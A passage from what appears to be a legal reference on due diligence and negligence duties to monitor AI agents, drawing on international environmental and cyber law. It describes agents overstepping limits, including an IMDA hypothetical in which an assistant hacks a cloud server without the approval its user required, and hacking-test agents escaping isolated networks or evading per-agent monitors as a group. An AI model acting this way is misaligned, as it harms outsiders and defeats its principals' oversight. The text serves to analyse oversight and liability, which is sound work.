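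In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice considered a state's duty to watch a private company. Uruguay had authorised the construction of a very large mill in 2005 on the river it shares with Argentina, and the mill had been running since November 2007 (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The Court held that, as well as adopting suitable rules, a state must be vigilant in enforcing them and must monitor what public and private operators do.

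The Court said that before work starts, the state must ensure that an environmental impact assessment is done if the project risks significant harm across the border. Once the plant is operating, its effects on the environment must be monitored continuously, where necessary for as long as the project lasts. The dispute arose under a treaty about the River Uruguay, but in 2025 the Court used the same passage on vigilance to explain the general customary duty.

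A state that applied *Pulp Mills* to AI agents would have to pass a law requiring companies to monitor them and also check whether the companies complied. The parallel duty for a deployer is to keep watching an agent after release. This is an argument by analogy, since the Court was judging Uruguay and not the owner of the mill.

The seabed regulations offer a model for shutdown capacity. A mining contractor is meant to guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to comply promptly with emergency orders. If it gives no guarantee, the sponsoring state must make sure that it provides one, or help the international authority to act in its place. An equivalent rule for agents would require a deployer to show, before running an agent, that it can shut the agent down.

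### Three agents compared

The calendar assistant in this comparison can read and change one person's calendar and send invitations, but has no other access. It will probably make mistakes, but most will be small and easy to reverse. A muddled appointment is not significant harm, so the no-harm principle would not normally apply, although consumer law might. Fixed limits on the assistant's tools provide most of the protection, and the provider can review a sample of runs and complaints afterwards. More detailed logging would record people's private appointments, and Besson includes respect for other people's rights among the limits on due diligence.

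If the provider gave the same assistant a web browser and the user's passwords, it could do what the gym-booking assistant did in the Australian example. It would then need closer monitoring, whatever its product name. The International Law Commission declined to list hazardous activities partly because it thought that, outside a few extremely hazardous fields, the risk depends mainly on the particular application, its context and how the operator runs it.

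The coding agent has credentials that let it change software customers are already using. A single wrong command could delete a hospital's records or interrupt a payment service in another country. Few commands are this dangerous, but the agent may issue thousands. The deployer decides what the credentials permit, and the main precautions are ordinary: backups, a separate login for the agent, and approval before it deletes anything. It is reasonable to hold irreversible actions until a person or an independent check approves them, and to let software review the rest shortly afterwards.

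All six factors favour a high level of care in the hacking evaluation, where a developer runs hundreds of agents to find out how well they can break into computers and removes the safeguards that would normally make them refuse. The agents are certain to attempt break-ins because that is their task. Only the boundary of the test network protects outsiders, who have not agreed to take part and may not know about the test. After the incidents of 2026, a developer can hardly call an escape unforeseeable. The developer also controls the whole exercise and usually has expert staff.

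The number of agents also affects how much care is needed. One agent may find a password, another may discover an open connection and a third may use both, so a monitor that scores each agent separately could miss an intrusion by the group. An alarm at the boundary should stop all the agents at once, without waiting for a person's approval. A developer that cannot provide this supervision should postpone the test.

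Making such tests too burdensome could reduce their number and leave everyone less safe, because developers run them to find dangerous abilities before criminals exploit them. A useful parallel is the climate opinion, in which the Court expects states to use technologies that reduce a risk, but with "prudence and caution" where those technologies create further risks. A hacking test without internet access keeps much of its value and exposes outsiders to far less danger. Some abilities may show only on live systems, and a developer would need the system owners' permission to test them.

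**This reference's own application of the factors; no court or regulator has set these levels**

| | Calendar assistant | Coding agent with production credentials | Large group of agents in a hacking evaluation with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and severity | Frequent small errors, mostly reversible | Occasional errors that could seriously damage customers' systems | Certain attempts to break in, with serious harm if an agent gets out |
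| Control and capacity | The provider sets the tools; the user sees the results | The deployer issues the credentials and can restrict them | The developer controls the whole test and has expert staff |
| Knowledge and technology | Simple limits on access are cheap and effective | Backups, separate logins and approval steps are standard tools | Earlier escapes are public; isolated networks are available |
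| Monitoring | Review of a sample of runs and of all complaints | Approval before irreversible actions; automated review of the rest within minutes | Live monitoring of each agent and of the group, with people on duty throughout |
| Logging | Changes and invitations, for long enough to undo mistakes | Every command, result and credential, in a store that the agent cannot alter | The same, plus chains of thought, messages between agents and network traffic |
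| Shutdown | The user can withdraw access; the provider can disable a faulty version | Someone with authority is reachable whenever the agent runs and can revoke its credentials within minutes | A boundary alarm halts the whole group automatically; staff rehearse this before the test |

The ranking of the three agents is more certain than the individual entries. Another lawyer or engineer might want automated review within seconds for the coding agent, or accept an hour if the agent works only on minor software. The entries describe what a deployer should do. Its government would have less to do for the calendar assistant, because general consumer and privacy law may be enough. For the hacking evaluation, a government that followed *Pulp Mills* would require a risk assessment before it began and check that the developer carried out the promised monitoring.

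### Whether so flexible a standard gives any guidance

A deployer might object that all of this is useful to a judge but not to an engineer, who must decide how closely to watch a test without knowing whether anything will go wrong. The judge already knows that the run went wrong. The case law doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a claimant could emphasise severity while the deployer emphasises cost, and both could cite the same opinion.

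The International Court of Justice conceded in 2025 that applying the standard "may be a complex operation", but it thought that the elements, alone or together, help to identify the right conduct and that a court should decide the matter objectively. Besson argues that a standard can vary without being indeterminate, because judicial reasoning leads to a definite conclusion in each case.

That reply shows that a judge can reach an answer, but not that a deployer could have predicted it. Prediction becomes easier as rulings accumulate, but courts rarely hear cases about AI agents, and Besson acknowledges that the standard needs further study in such areas. The objection therefore defeats any claim to derive exact numbers from these authorities. A deployer cannot learn from them whether an alarm must reach a person within two minutes or twenty. Regulators and technical bodies would have to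 set such limits, much as the experts in *Trail Smelter* helped to do for one plant.

The objection is much less persuasive against the minimum duties, which apply to states at every level of risk that triggers due diligence and have fairly clear equivalents for deployers:

- **Assess the risk before starting, and again when it changes.** In *Pulp Mills*, the Court held that a party planning works liable to affect the river had not exercised due diligence if it made no assessment. The depth of the assessment can vary, and the climate opinion accepts general procedures that cover several kinds of activity. A deployer could assess a whole class of calendar assistants together, but should assess a hacking evaluation individually.
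- **Make rules and enforce them.** A ban on internet access does not amount to much if nobody checks whether the network blocks it.
- **Keep watching once the activity has begun.** Besides the continuous monitoring in *Pulp Mills*, the 2001 articles, in the text that the United Nations published, call for "suitable monitoring mechanisms".
- **Respond to plausible signs of danger.** A deployer does not have to abandon every test after an odd result, but it has to find out what happened.
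- **Use readily available precautions that suit the risk.** Limited means can reduce what a party must do, but not to nothing.

*Pulp Mills* shows that a state can be found in breach of such duties even when the court finds no substantive breach. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to cooperate with Argentina and the joint river commission while the mills were being planned. It did not find that authorising the mill breached Uruguay's substantive obligations to protect the environment.

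Lawyers disagree about how far this goes when no harm follows. Besson reports a dispute over whether it makes sense to separate procedural duties of prevention from substantive ones at all. Compensation is a separate matter. In the seabed regime, a sponsoring state is liable only if its own failure caused damage, and ITLOS held that the claimant must prove causation. A deployer's missing risk assessment would therefore be evidence of carelessness, but a victim would normally still have to show that an assessment would have made a difference.

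Besson also warns that procedures can displace judgement. States like duties they can tick off, and courts like them because a judge can check whether a document exists without being accused of activism. Companies face the same temptation. A deployer might assess the risk, adopt a monitoring policy and log every action, but leave the alarms unread. Completing all the minimum steps therefore does not prove that a party took enough care, although skipping one is strong evidence that it took too little.

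## Deciding whether there is a duty to look: the cyber precedent

A party that must respond to signs of danger does not necessarily have to look for them. States have argued about this over computer networks for more than a decade. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice expected a state to monitor the companies it authorises, but the governments that have addressed the point for cyberspace deny that they must monitor everything that happens on the networks in their territory. A deployer that would rather not monitor its AI agents might claim the same exemption, but whether it applies depends on the governments' reasons for it.

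### From mined waters to computer networks

Lawyers could easily extend the *Corfu Channel* rule to cables and servers because these stand on some state's territory. On this view, a state must not knowingly let others use them to violate other states' rights. The rule is attractive because attackers hide behind rented servers and false addresses, so victims often cannot prove who attacked them. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) presents due diligence as a way round this problem. The victim does not have to identify the attacker if it can show that the state the attack came from failed to take reasonable care, much as Britain never had to prove who had laid the mines. Coco and de Souza Dias later wrote *'Handle with Care'*, the chapter on AI.

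The best-known attempt to spell out the rule is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which Michael Schmitt edited. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE). It is not legally binding, although governments cite it. According to *Due diligence*, an entry in CCDCOE's online guide to cyber law, the experts unanimously regarded due diligence as an existing legal obligation.

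Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that "affect the rights of, and produce serious adverse consequences for, other states". When private hackers carry out the operation, the experts ask whether it would have been unlawful if the host state had done it.

The consequences need not be physical. The Czech government, for example, counts interference with critical infrastructure. But Denmark excludes "inconveniences or minor disruptions", so an intrusion that does no damage would probably fall below the threshold. Coco and de Souza Dias object that the *Corfu Channel* judgment contains no such threshold and think the experts borrowed it from the no-harm principle. They would reach a similar result for trivial incidents because briefly defacing an unimportant government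 website, for example, may not violate any right of the state that owns it.

The rule covers constructive as well as actual knowledge, so once a state knows or should know of the operation, Rule 7 requires it to take all measures feasible in the circumstances to end it. The experts limited the duty to operations that are under way or, at most, imminent. They rejected a general duty to prevent future operations, so states need not continuously monitor their networks. The experts doubted that states could technically prevent such frequent and fast operations, and they worried about privacy.

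A state can be at fault for what it should have known without having a duty to look, if constructive knowledge means what a state with ordinary arrangements would have learned in the normal course of events. On that reading, a state is not in breach merely because it did not inspect its networks. Its failure to inspect matters only if an ordinary state would have noticed the attack.

### An attack through an unwatched server

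Suppose a company in Country A runs an AI agent that rents a server in Country B and uses it to encrypt patient records at a public hospital in Country C. Nobody in B's government notices. Under the Tallinn rules, C's lawyers would first have to show a serious enough effect on C's rights. That should not be difficult, since the Czech Republic's 2024 position paper gives harm to medical facilities as an example of serious adverse consequences.

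B did not actually know about the attack. The harder question is whether it should have known. Norway suggested in 2021 that a state is more likely to have constructive knowledge of an operation that uses publicly known and easily detected malware than of one that uses sophisticated, previously unknown malware. If B's national computer emergency team had already listed the server as compromised, B probably should have known. If the agent wrote new code and finished within two hours, B is probably not in breach, even though it might have discovered the attack by inspecting all of its internet traffic.

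Once C notifies B on Tuesday, B can no longer plead ignorance, and the obvious feasible measure is to order the hosting company to disconnect the server. The Dutch government gave a similar example in 2019, saying that it might ask another country to shut down servers whether or not a state was behind the attack. If B acts promptly and the agent continues from a server elsewhere, B has still met its duty, because it is a duty of conduct. If B refuses to investigate, it breaches that duty. Austria's 2024 paper describes a similar case, in which a gang encrypts a foreign ministry's files and the host state rejects the victim's notification even though it knows about the gang.

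Country A's government can make the same argument as B's until somebody alerts it, but the company in A cannot. The company could have recorded every command its agent issued, including the one that rented the server, and found out without a letter from C.

### Norm 13(c) and the talks since 2015

Governments have been more cautious than the Tallinn experts. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on voluntary norms for the use of information and communications technology. Under norm 13(c), states should not "knowingly allow" anyone to commit internationally wrongful acts with such technology from their territory. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report, but the experts had expressly described the norms as non-binding.

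A later group added a commentary in its 2021 report to the United Nations. Under this commentary, a state that is aware of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, or that receives a good-faith notification of one, should take reasonable and feasible steps to "detect, investigate and address the situation". A state that lacks the capacity may ask other states or private companies for help. The victim should notify the state concerned, which should acknowledge the notification. Acknowledging it does not mean accepting that it is accurate. A state is not responsible for an attack merely because the attack came from its territory.

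A reluctant deployer would rely on the commentary's statement that nobody expects states to be able to monitor "all ICT activities within their territory", or to have to. But not having to monitor "all" activities does not excuse states from every kind of monitoring. The experts expected a state to investigate once it had a warning, though they did not require it to look for the first sign of trouble.

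The next round of talks ran from 2021 to 2025 in a working group open to every member state. In *International law*, a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) report that states discussed due diligence in substance but could not agree on its limits or on whether it is a legal obligation. The group's final report mentions due diligence only in a list of topics and in a sentence saying that states had expressed different views. Individual states did make their positions clearer. Twenty-three had published papers on international law in cyberspace when the talks began, twelve more did so during the talks, and Belgium and Slovenia followed afterwards.

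The discussions now have a permanent forum, the UN Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Russia used the session to press for legally binding agreements on information security, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. Other states have long replied that existing law is sufficient and only needs interpretation. The Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December (Global Partners Digital, 2026). For now, norm 13(c) and its commentary are the most detailed text on the subject that governments have agreed on.

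### Which states accept a binding duty

CCDCOE treats due diligence as binding law in cyberspace and lists twelve states that support this view, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The table compares some of the position papers CCDCOE quotes. Several are old, and New Zealand and the United Kingdom have since issued updated positions, so each entry shows what the government held at the date given.

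**Selected positions on due diligence in cyberspace**

| State or group | Is there a binding duty? | Knowledge that triggers action | Monitoring and prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Knew or should have known; control of territory alone does not prove it | Necessary measures within the state's capacity |
| Australia (2020) | A state "should take reasonable steps" | Is aware of the act | A state may be unable to prevent all misuse |
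| Austria (2024) | Yes | Knew or should have known | No duty to monitor at all times, but a duty to have minimum infrastructure |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | Knew or should have known | No general monitoring, but "a reasonable degree of vigilance" |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes | Constructive knowledge can be enough | No duty to monitor all activity, but a duty to act on an identifiable risk |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | Knew or should have known | No duty to monitor all activity |
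| Canada (2022) | Still studying the matter | Knowledge of the activity | A state with limited means may fail to detect an attack without fault |
| Israel (2020) | No | Not stated | Voluntary cooperation between national emergency teams |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | Actual knowledge only, if there is a duty | No duty to monitor all activity |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No specific customary rule yet | Not stated | Practicable steps within a state's capacity |
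| United States (2021) | Not as a general obligation | Notification of harmful activity | Reasonable steps after notification |

Supporters of a binding duty clearly outnumber its declared opponents, because the African Union adopted its position on behalf of 55 member states. That majority does not by itself create a customary rule, which requires consistent practice by states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law demands that practice. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified enough of either, although in 2011 it had listed due diligence in cybersecurity as an emerging norm. Israel has seen little practice beyond emergency teams exchanging information voluntarily.

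In practice, the sceptics are closer to the majority than this suggests. Even the United States accepts that a state "must take reasonable steps" after notification. On nearly every view, then, a state with actual knowledge is expected to take some action, though governments disagree on whether this is a legal obligation. Many governments also accept constructive knowledge, but Ireland, one of them, acknowledges that states have no shared understanding of when it is enough. None of the papers in the table accepts a duty to monitor everything.

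These differences would matter if Australia brought a claim over the Medicare portal break-in. Its 2020 paper covers a state that "is aware" of a wrongful act and doesn't mention a state that should have been aware. The United States could argue that Australia was asking for more than it had endorsed. Australia could reply that its paper was not meant to be exhaustive and that the general law goes further. But the two governments' statements overlap only once the United States has been told.

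### Several duties instead of one label

Coco and de Souza Dias argue that due diligence is a standard of conduct found in many obligations, and that those obligations apply to computers unless states have made an exception. They therefore think lawyers spend too much time asking whether a rule called "cyber due diligence" exists. On their view, no state has to show that a special cyber rule has emerged, just as no state would need a new rule against polluting rivers each time someone used a new chemical.

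They identify four sets of duties. The first two are the *Corfu Channel* rule and the no-harm principle. The third requires states to protect human rights within their jurisdiction, including against companies and criminals. The fourth comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires states to ensure respect for its rules and to protect civilians from the effects of attacks.

These duties differ in whether they require a state to look for harm. Coco and de Souza Dias find no duty in the *Corfu Channel* rule to seek out knowledge of harmful acts, but they do find a duty to set up the minimum governmental infrastructure that makes such knowledge possible, which they think is probably a duty of result. Without this duty, a state could avoid responsibility by never acquiring the means to know. They think the no-harm principle may require more active vigilance because it also covers unlikely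 but disastrous events. Human rights law sometimes goes further and requires a state to look for violations.

They also reject the Tallinn experts' reasons for excluding prevention. A flexible duty never demands the impossible, so the difficulty of stopping every attack doesn't justify dropping the duty to try. On their reading, the duty depends on how much a state knows about a serious risk, however far off the attack may be. Ireland's paper similarly requires action against an identifiable risk. On this view, a government that learned of a company's plan to test hacking agents on a badly isolated network would have to act before any agent got out. On the Tallinn experts' reading, its duty might begin only when an intrusion was imminent.

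Coco and de Souza Dias add that a state with monitoring technology that can anticipate attacks must use it as far as possible within the limits of human rights law. This would give states, like deployers, some incentive not to look closely. *The responsibility to inspect*, an article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also raises this problem. The duty to have minimum infrastructure reduces that incentive but does not remove it.

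Their argument faces three substantial replies. Britain argued in 2021 that states had called norm 13(c) non-binding because there was not enough practice to support a specific legal rule. It seems hard to maintain that governments were already bound when they chose the word "voluntary" after years of negotiation. Canada remains undecided, but it answers in its paper that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one on the same subject. Governments often repeat legal duties in political documents, but they seldom do so while several of them openly deny that the duty exists.

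Israel objects to the comparison because most modern law on due diligence comes from environmental disputes, where the state controls or at least oversees the dangerous activity, such as a polluting power plant. Israel describes cyberspace, by contrast, as "mostly private and decentralized". This is a strong argument against applying *Pulp Mills* to all internet traffic. It is weaker against the *Corfu Channel* rule, since Albania had neither licensed nor supervised the minelayers, but the court based that ruling on Albania's actual knowledge.

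A practical reply is that the patchwork does not produce a usable standard. Each duty has its own trigger, threshold and consequences, and a human rights claim by a victim abroad must first show that the victim was within the state's jurisdiction, which courts and scholars dispute. A government could accept all four sets of duties and still not know how much of its network to watch. Coco and de Souza Dias have the stronger argument that states have legal duties in cyberspace, since even most sceptics accept that international law applies there, but they have not shown that those duties together require routine monitoring.

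### Watching a network and watching one's own agents

Governments avoided general monitoring mostly because private companies own most of the networks and strangers use them for purposes the government did not choose. A deployer has more control because it sets up its own agent. If the agent can send email or reach the open internet, the deployer has allowed this or at least failed to prevent it.

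The *Corfu Channel* rule may even be too lenient a comparison. As Coco and de Souza Dias read it, the rule concerns what third parties do, whereas the no-harm principle also applies when the state itself causes the harm. A deployer whose own agent breaks into a hospital's network is closer to a state that causes the harm itself. Marques argues on the International Law Blog that if a state deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, the law should treat harm from the tool's predictable behaviour as foreseeable. He is discussing states' own operations, not companies, but the relationship between operator and tool is the same.

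Some cyber lawyers distinguish between a state's own machines and the private networks around them. Coco and de Souza Dias mention a proposal to presume that a state knew of an attack from non-commercial infrastructure under its exclusive control, unless it can prove otherwise. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, rejects a presumption of knowledge but discusses a "duty to have known" as part of a state's institutional capacity. A court could apply the milder approach to a deployer without presuming knowledge, by asking only what the deployer could readily have learned from its own system.

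Speed and volume are also smaller obstacles for a deployer than for a government. No government could hold back all the traffic in its territory until someone checked it, but a deployer can make an agent wait for approval before deleting a database. It can also record each command as the agent issues it and have software read every record. Because the deployer decides how many agents to run, it has some control over how much there is to monitor.

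The states' exemption therefore gives a deployer little help, but that does not by itself oblige the deployer to monitor. The duty in international law binds states, so a company's obligation would have to come from domestic negligence law, a statute or a contract. The cyber precedent can only influence how a judge or legislator understands reasonable care.

The most useful model is the two-part duty that Coco and de Souza Dias describe for states. A state must have the basic means to detect harmful operations, and it must make a reasonable effort to use those means. For a deployer whose agents could seriously harm outsiders, the basic means would be a record of what each agent did and a monitor that can raise an alarm. A deployer with neither could not defend itself by saying it had responded well to every alarm it received. How closely a deployer must watch its agents beyond that minimum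 would depend on the risk.

Such a duty would cover the deployer's own agents, not the internet at large. In the hospital example, the company in A should notice that its agent has rented an unexpected server. It might not be able to see what happens on that server afterwards, including whether the agent has started a copy of itself there. The deployer therefore has a reason to check the agent's actions at the boundary, while it can still see them.

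Governments remain largely exempt. A state does not have to read the logs of every agent in its territory, and it would be alarming if it tried. But Israel's distinction between power plants and the internet is a reason not to make the exemption complete. A few identifiable companies run large-scale tests of hacking agents, and a government can regulate and inspect them much as it does power plants. The millions of people who use an assistant to manage their calendars are more like ordinary internet users. A government could reasonably supervise the tests closely and leave the assistants to general law.

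### Where privacy and scale still count

Privacy is a weak objection to monitoring an internal hacking test on a simulated network, where the data need not concern any real person. It is a strong objection when an agent works through somebody's email, because the owner of the mailbox may have agreed to monitoring but the people who wrote to that person have not. The 2021 United Nations commentary warns that arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance can harm human rights, "particularly the right to privacy". That warning is for states, but a company that read everything its customers' agents handled would create a similar problem, and a government could later demand the company's records.

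A deployer can reduce the conflict by watching actions more closely than content. Suppose a booking assistant changes another customer's reservation. Detecting this requires knowing which record the assistant altered and under whose authority, but not reading the user's private messages. Software can check routine actions, and a person can read the surrounding material only after an alarm. This approach will miss some harm, because sending a cruel or fraudulent message is the same action as sending a harmless one. Where that kind of harm is serious, the deployer may have to examine content and justify the intrusion.

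Scale is a problem mainly for companies that run agents for many customers. If a provider's agents complete ten million runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, it would raise about ten thousand false alarms a day. Requiring a person to review every flagged run would then be unrealistic, though an automatic pause or a check by a second monitor might still be feasible. The provider can fairly argue for cheaper methods, but it chose to operate at this scale and earns money from it, so having no monitoring would be hard to justify.

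The comparison with states is closest for a company that only rents out servers. It resembles Country B because strangers run their own programs on its machines, it may have promised not to inspect them, and it can't easily tell an AI agent from any other software. The states' approach seems reasonable for such a company, which should keep a working address for complaints, act on credible warnings and look into signs of abuse that an ordinary hosting business would notice. The company in Country A, which started the agent and gave it the means to rent a server, has no comparable reason to wait for a complaint.

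## Working out what states, developers and deployers each owe

When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the company that ran it and the government of that company's country may both be at fault, the company for not monitoring its agent and the government for not requiring companies to do so. The two claims usually have to go to separate courts, because international tribunals mostly hear claims between states, while claims against companies go to domestic courts.

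### What the company knew and what its government knew

In 2001, the International Law Commission set out when an act counts as a state's own. A state is responsible for its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and for anyone who exercises governmental authority or acts on its instructions or under its control. It is also responsible for conduct that it later adopts. Anything else a private company does remains the company's act. By the same reasoning, the knowledge of the company's engineers does not count as the state's merely because they work on its territory.

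The International Court of Justice drew this line in 1980, after militants had seized the United States embassy in Tehran. The court did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act, but it held Iran responsible for doing nothing to protect the embassy when the authorities knew it needed protection and had the means to provide it. Iran became responsible for the occupation itself once its leaders endorsed it.

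Suppose a court found that OpenAI should have known by 19 June that its agent had entered the Australian portal. The United States government's duty to act would start separately, and only once somebody told it about the entry or reasonable supervision would have uncovered it. If Australia complained that the United States had failed to prevent the entry, the relevant date would be earlier, when American officials should have learned that companies were running such tests with weak safeguards.

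Sometimes the two kinds of knowledge are the same. When Britain's AI Security Institute runs agents, the state knows what the institute's staff know. If a government stations an inspector at a company and the inspector reads an alarm, the government has actual knowledge of that alarm. A company that tests hacking agents for an intelligence agency is a harder case, because the International Court of Justice has required state control of the particular operation, not just general support.

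The state does not run the agent, so its duty is to regulate, supervise and enforce, as *Pulp Mills* required of Uruguay. It fails to regulate if it has no law on dangerous internal tests, to supervise if no agency can demand a company's logs, and to enforce if an agency finds a badly isolated test and lets it continue. If the state does all three competently and the company hides the test, the state has probably met its duty, even though the company has not.

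More than one state may owe this duty. For example, a developer in California might supply the model to a deployer in Singapore, which runs its agent on servers in Ireland. Each government would answer for its own supervision.

### How the standard reaches companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply due diligence to companies most directly. They rest on a state's duty to protect people from abuses by companies, a company's responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy. Under the Principles, a company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on what it finds, track whether its response works, and report on that response. For a deployer, tracking would include checking whether its monitors detect problems.

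What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help repair the damage. If the harm is only linked to its products through a business relationship, it should use whatever leverage it has to reduce the harm. A deployer whose agent publishes patients' records would normally count as causing or contributing to the harm. The developer of the underlying model might also have contributed, for instance by hiding the model's known tendency to evade restrictions, or its product might only be linked to the harm.

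The Principles protect human rights rather than computers, so an agent that enters an empty server may not harm any right they cover. The official commentary also warns companies not to assume that due diligence will automatically protect them from liability. The Principles do not bind companies, but some legislatures have made similar duties binding. France, for example, has required its largest companies since 2017 to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment.

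Where no statute applies, claimants in common-law countries rely mainly on negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable party, and so caused damage that was not too remote. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's infocommunications and media regulator, IMDA, examines how negligence law would apply to agents. IMDA convened more than twenty lawyers from government, universities and business, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

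The group worked through an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant sold by Company Y to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, which is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers suffer identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. In its chain of thought, the agent judged the hack to be high-impact, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

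The group doubted that Company Y owed Z a duty of care. Damage was foreseeable, but common-law courts often also require a close enough relationship between the parties, and a duty to everyone an agent might reach looks like a duty to the whole world. Some members answered that the more control a company has over an agent, the closer its relationship to potential victims. That seems the better view where an agent has live internet access, since drivers also owe care to pedestrians they cannot identify in advance.

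### Is surprising behaviour foreseeable?

Even if Company Y owed Z a duty, it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the hack. According to IMDA, a duty of care depends on whether some harm was foreseeable, and damages depend on whether the type of harm that occurred was foreseeable. Exactly how the harm came about generally need not be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and one exploded and burned a boy. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

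The group gave the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money. On this reasoning, much surprising behaviour only causes a familiar harm in a surprising way. But the line between the type of harm and the way it is caused can be fine. Alice's case is easy if the type of harm is "loss of data", but Company Y has a better defence if it is "loss of data through a criminal intrusion". The group thought the hack was arguably an abnormal escalation from booking a class.

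The group finished its discussions in May 2026, before the break-in at the Australian portal. Such incidents make it harder to call an intrusion abnormal today, but a court must judge foreseeability by what a reasonable company would have anticipated at the time of the alleged carelessness.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to stress the novel chain of events. He wants American courts to adopt the claimants' general description when deciding whether a developer owed a duty, and so accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. He argues that the unpredictability results partly from developers' design choices, since they often put performance ahead of interpretability. He would leave detailed examination of the facts to breach and causation.

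This argument is persuasive about autonomy, which a developer or deployer can reduce by requiring approval for certain actions. It is weaker about opacity, because a developer may have had no interpretable model that could do the same work, so that its only real choice was whether to offer the product. Abungu also limits his proposal to personal injury, so it does not directly help a computer owner who has suffered only financial loss.

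Other scholars he discusses reach similar conclusions by different reasoning. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not, and Maarten Herbosch looks to the category of harm. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident, because it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable. Most of these scholars therefore reject the defence that an agent's behaviour was surprising, but a deployer cannot yet count on a court to agree.

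It is also unclear whose knowledge counts when software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA discusses, a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led a program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. If courts applied that approach to agents, a deployer could escape liability by showing that no programmer had contemplated the act. The dissenting judge looked at what a reasonable trader would have thought of the transaction. That approach is closer to constructive knowledge and suits agents better, because often no human has decided what they will do.

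### The price of a precaution

Once harm is foreseeable, a court must decide which precautions a reasonable party would have taken. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Hand concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, but he did not require an attendant at all hours.

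A deployer can apply the formula to a single monitor. Suppose its agents complete 200,000 runs a year and, without the monitor, have a 2% chance in that year of causing one serious intrusion that would cost outsiders $20 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year. The monitor flags 70% of intrusions, and staff stop half of those before they do damage, so it prevents 35% of the expected loss, or $140,000 a year.

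The software costs $50,000 a year. Its 0.5% false positive rate produces about 1,000 false alarms, which cost $40 each to review. The total burden is $90,000, so a deployer that did not use the monitor would be negligent. The table shows how two changes in the circumstances affect the result. All the figures are invented.

| | Staff on duty day and night | Nobody on duty at night | Most internet access already blocked |
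|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss without the monitor | $400,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of that loss the monitor prevents | 35% | 17.5% | 35% |
| Loss prevented | $140,000 | $70,000 | $14,000 |
| Annual cost of the monitor | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Negligent to do without it? | Yes | No, taken alone | No |

The deployer with nobody on duty at night may still be liable. If night cover cost $40,000, it and the monitor would together cost $130,000 and prevent $140,000 of loss, so a reasonable deployer would buy both. In the last column, the monitor adds little because a cheaper precaution has already removed most of the danger.

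The result also depends heavily on *P*, the annual probability of an intrusion. With staff on duty day and night, the monitor is worth its cost only if *P* is above about 1.3%, and few deployers could say confidently whether theirs is 1% or 2%. Htin suggests in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that requiring failures to be reported to a central database would improve such estimates.

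Htin is more worried about *B*. When a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see, no amount of effort lets a doctor check the result, so the burden is practically infinite. He also fears that courts will reason backwards from the accident to the missing precaution. Monitoring what an agent does is usually an easier case, because an engineer can see that the agent has connected to an unknown party's server, and the price of the tool that raises the alarm can be counted towards *B*.

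### When the whole industry is careless

A deployer might reply that hardly anyone in its industry uses such a monitor. Hand dealt with that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing weather warnings by radio, but neither of these two had a working receiver.

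Hand held the tugs unseaworthy despite the owner's argument that most tugs did not carry receivers. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges.

Hand's principle went further than the case required, because some tugs did carry radios and there was no settled custom against them. He remarked that where some owners thought a device necessary, a court could at least find the others "too slack". For AI agents, this means a few careful developers can make it harder for the rest to defend their practice. An alarm on unexpected network connections is a good modern equivalent of the radio, unlike an experimental monitor that only one laboratory can run, which may be new but is hardly "available".

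Common practice still counts as evidence, and in some fields it counts for more. Many American courts judge doctors largely by what other doctors do. AI developers might ask for similar deference, but agent monitoring lacks the long-established professional standards that medicine has.

### The case for strict liability

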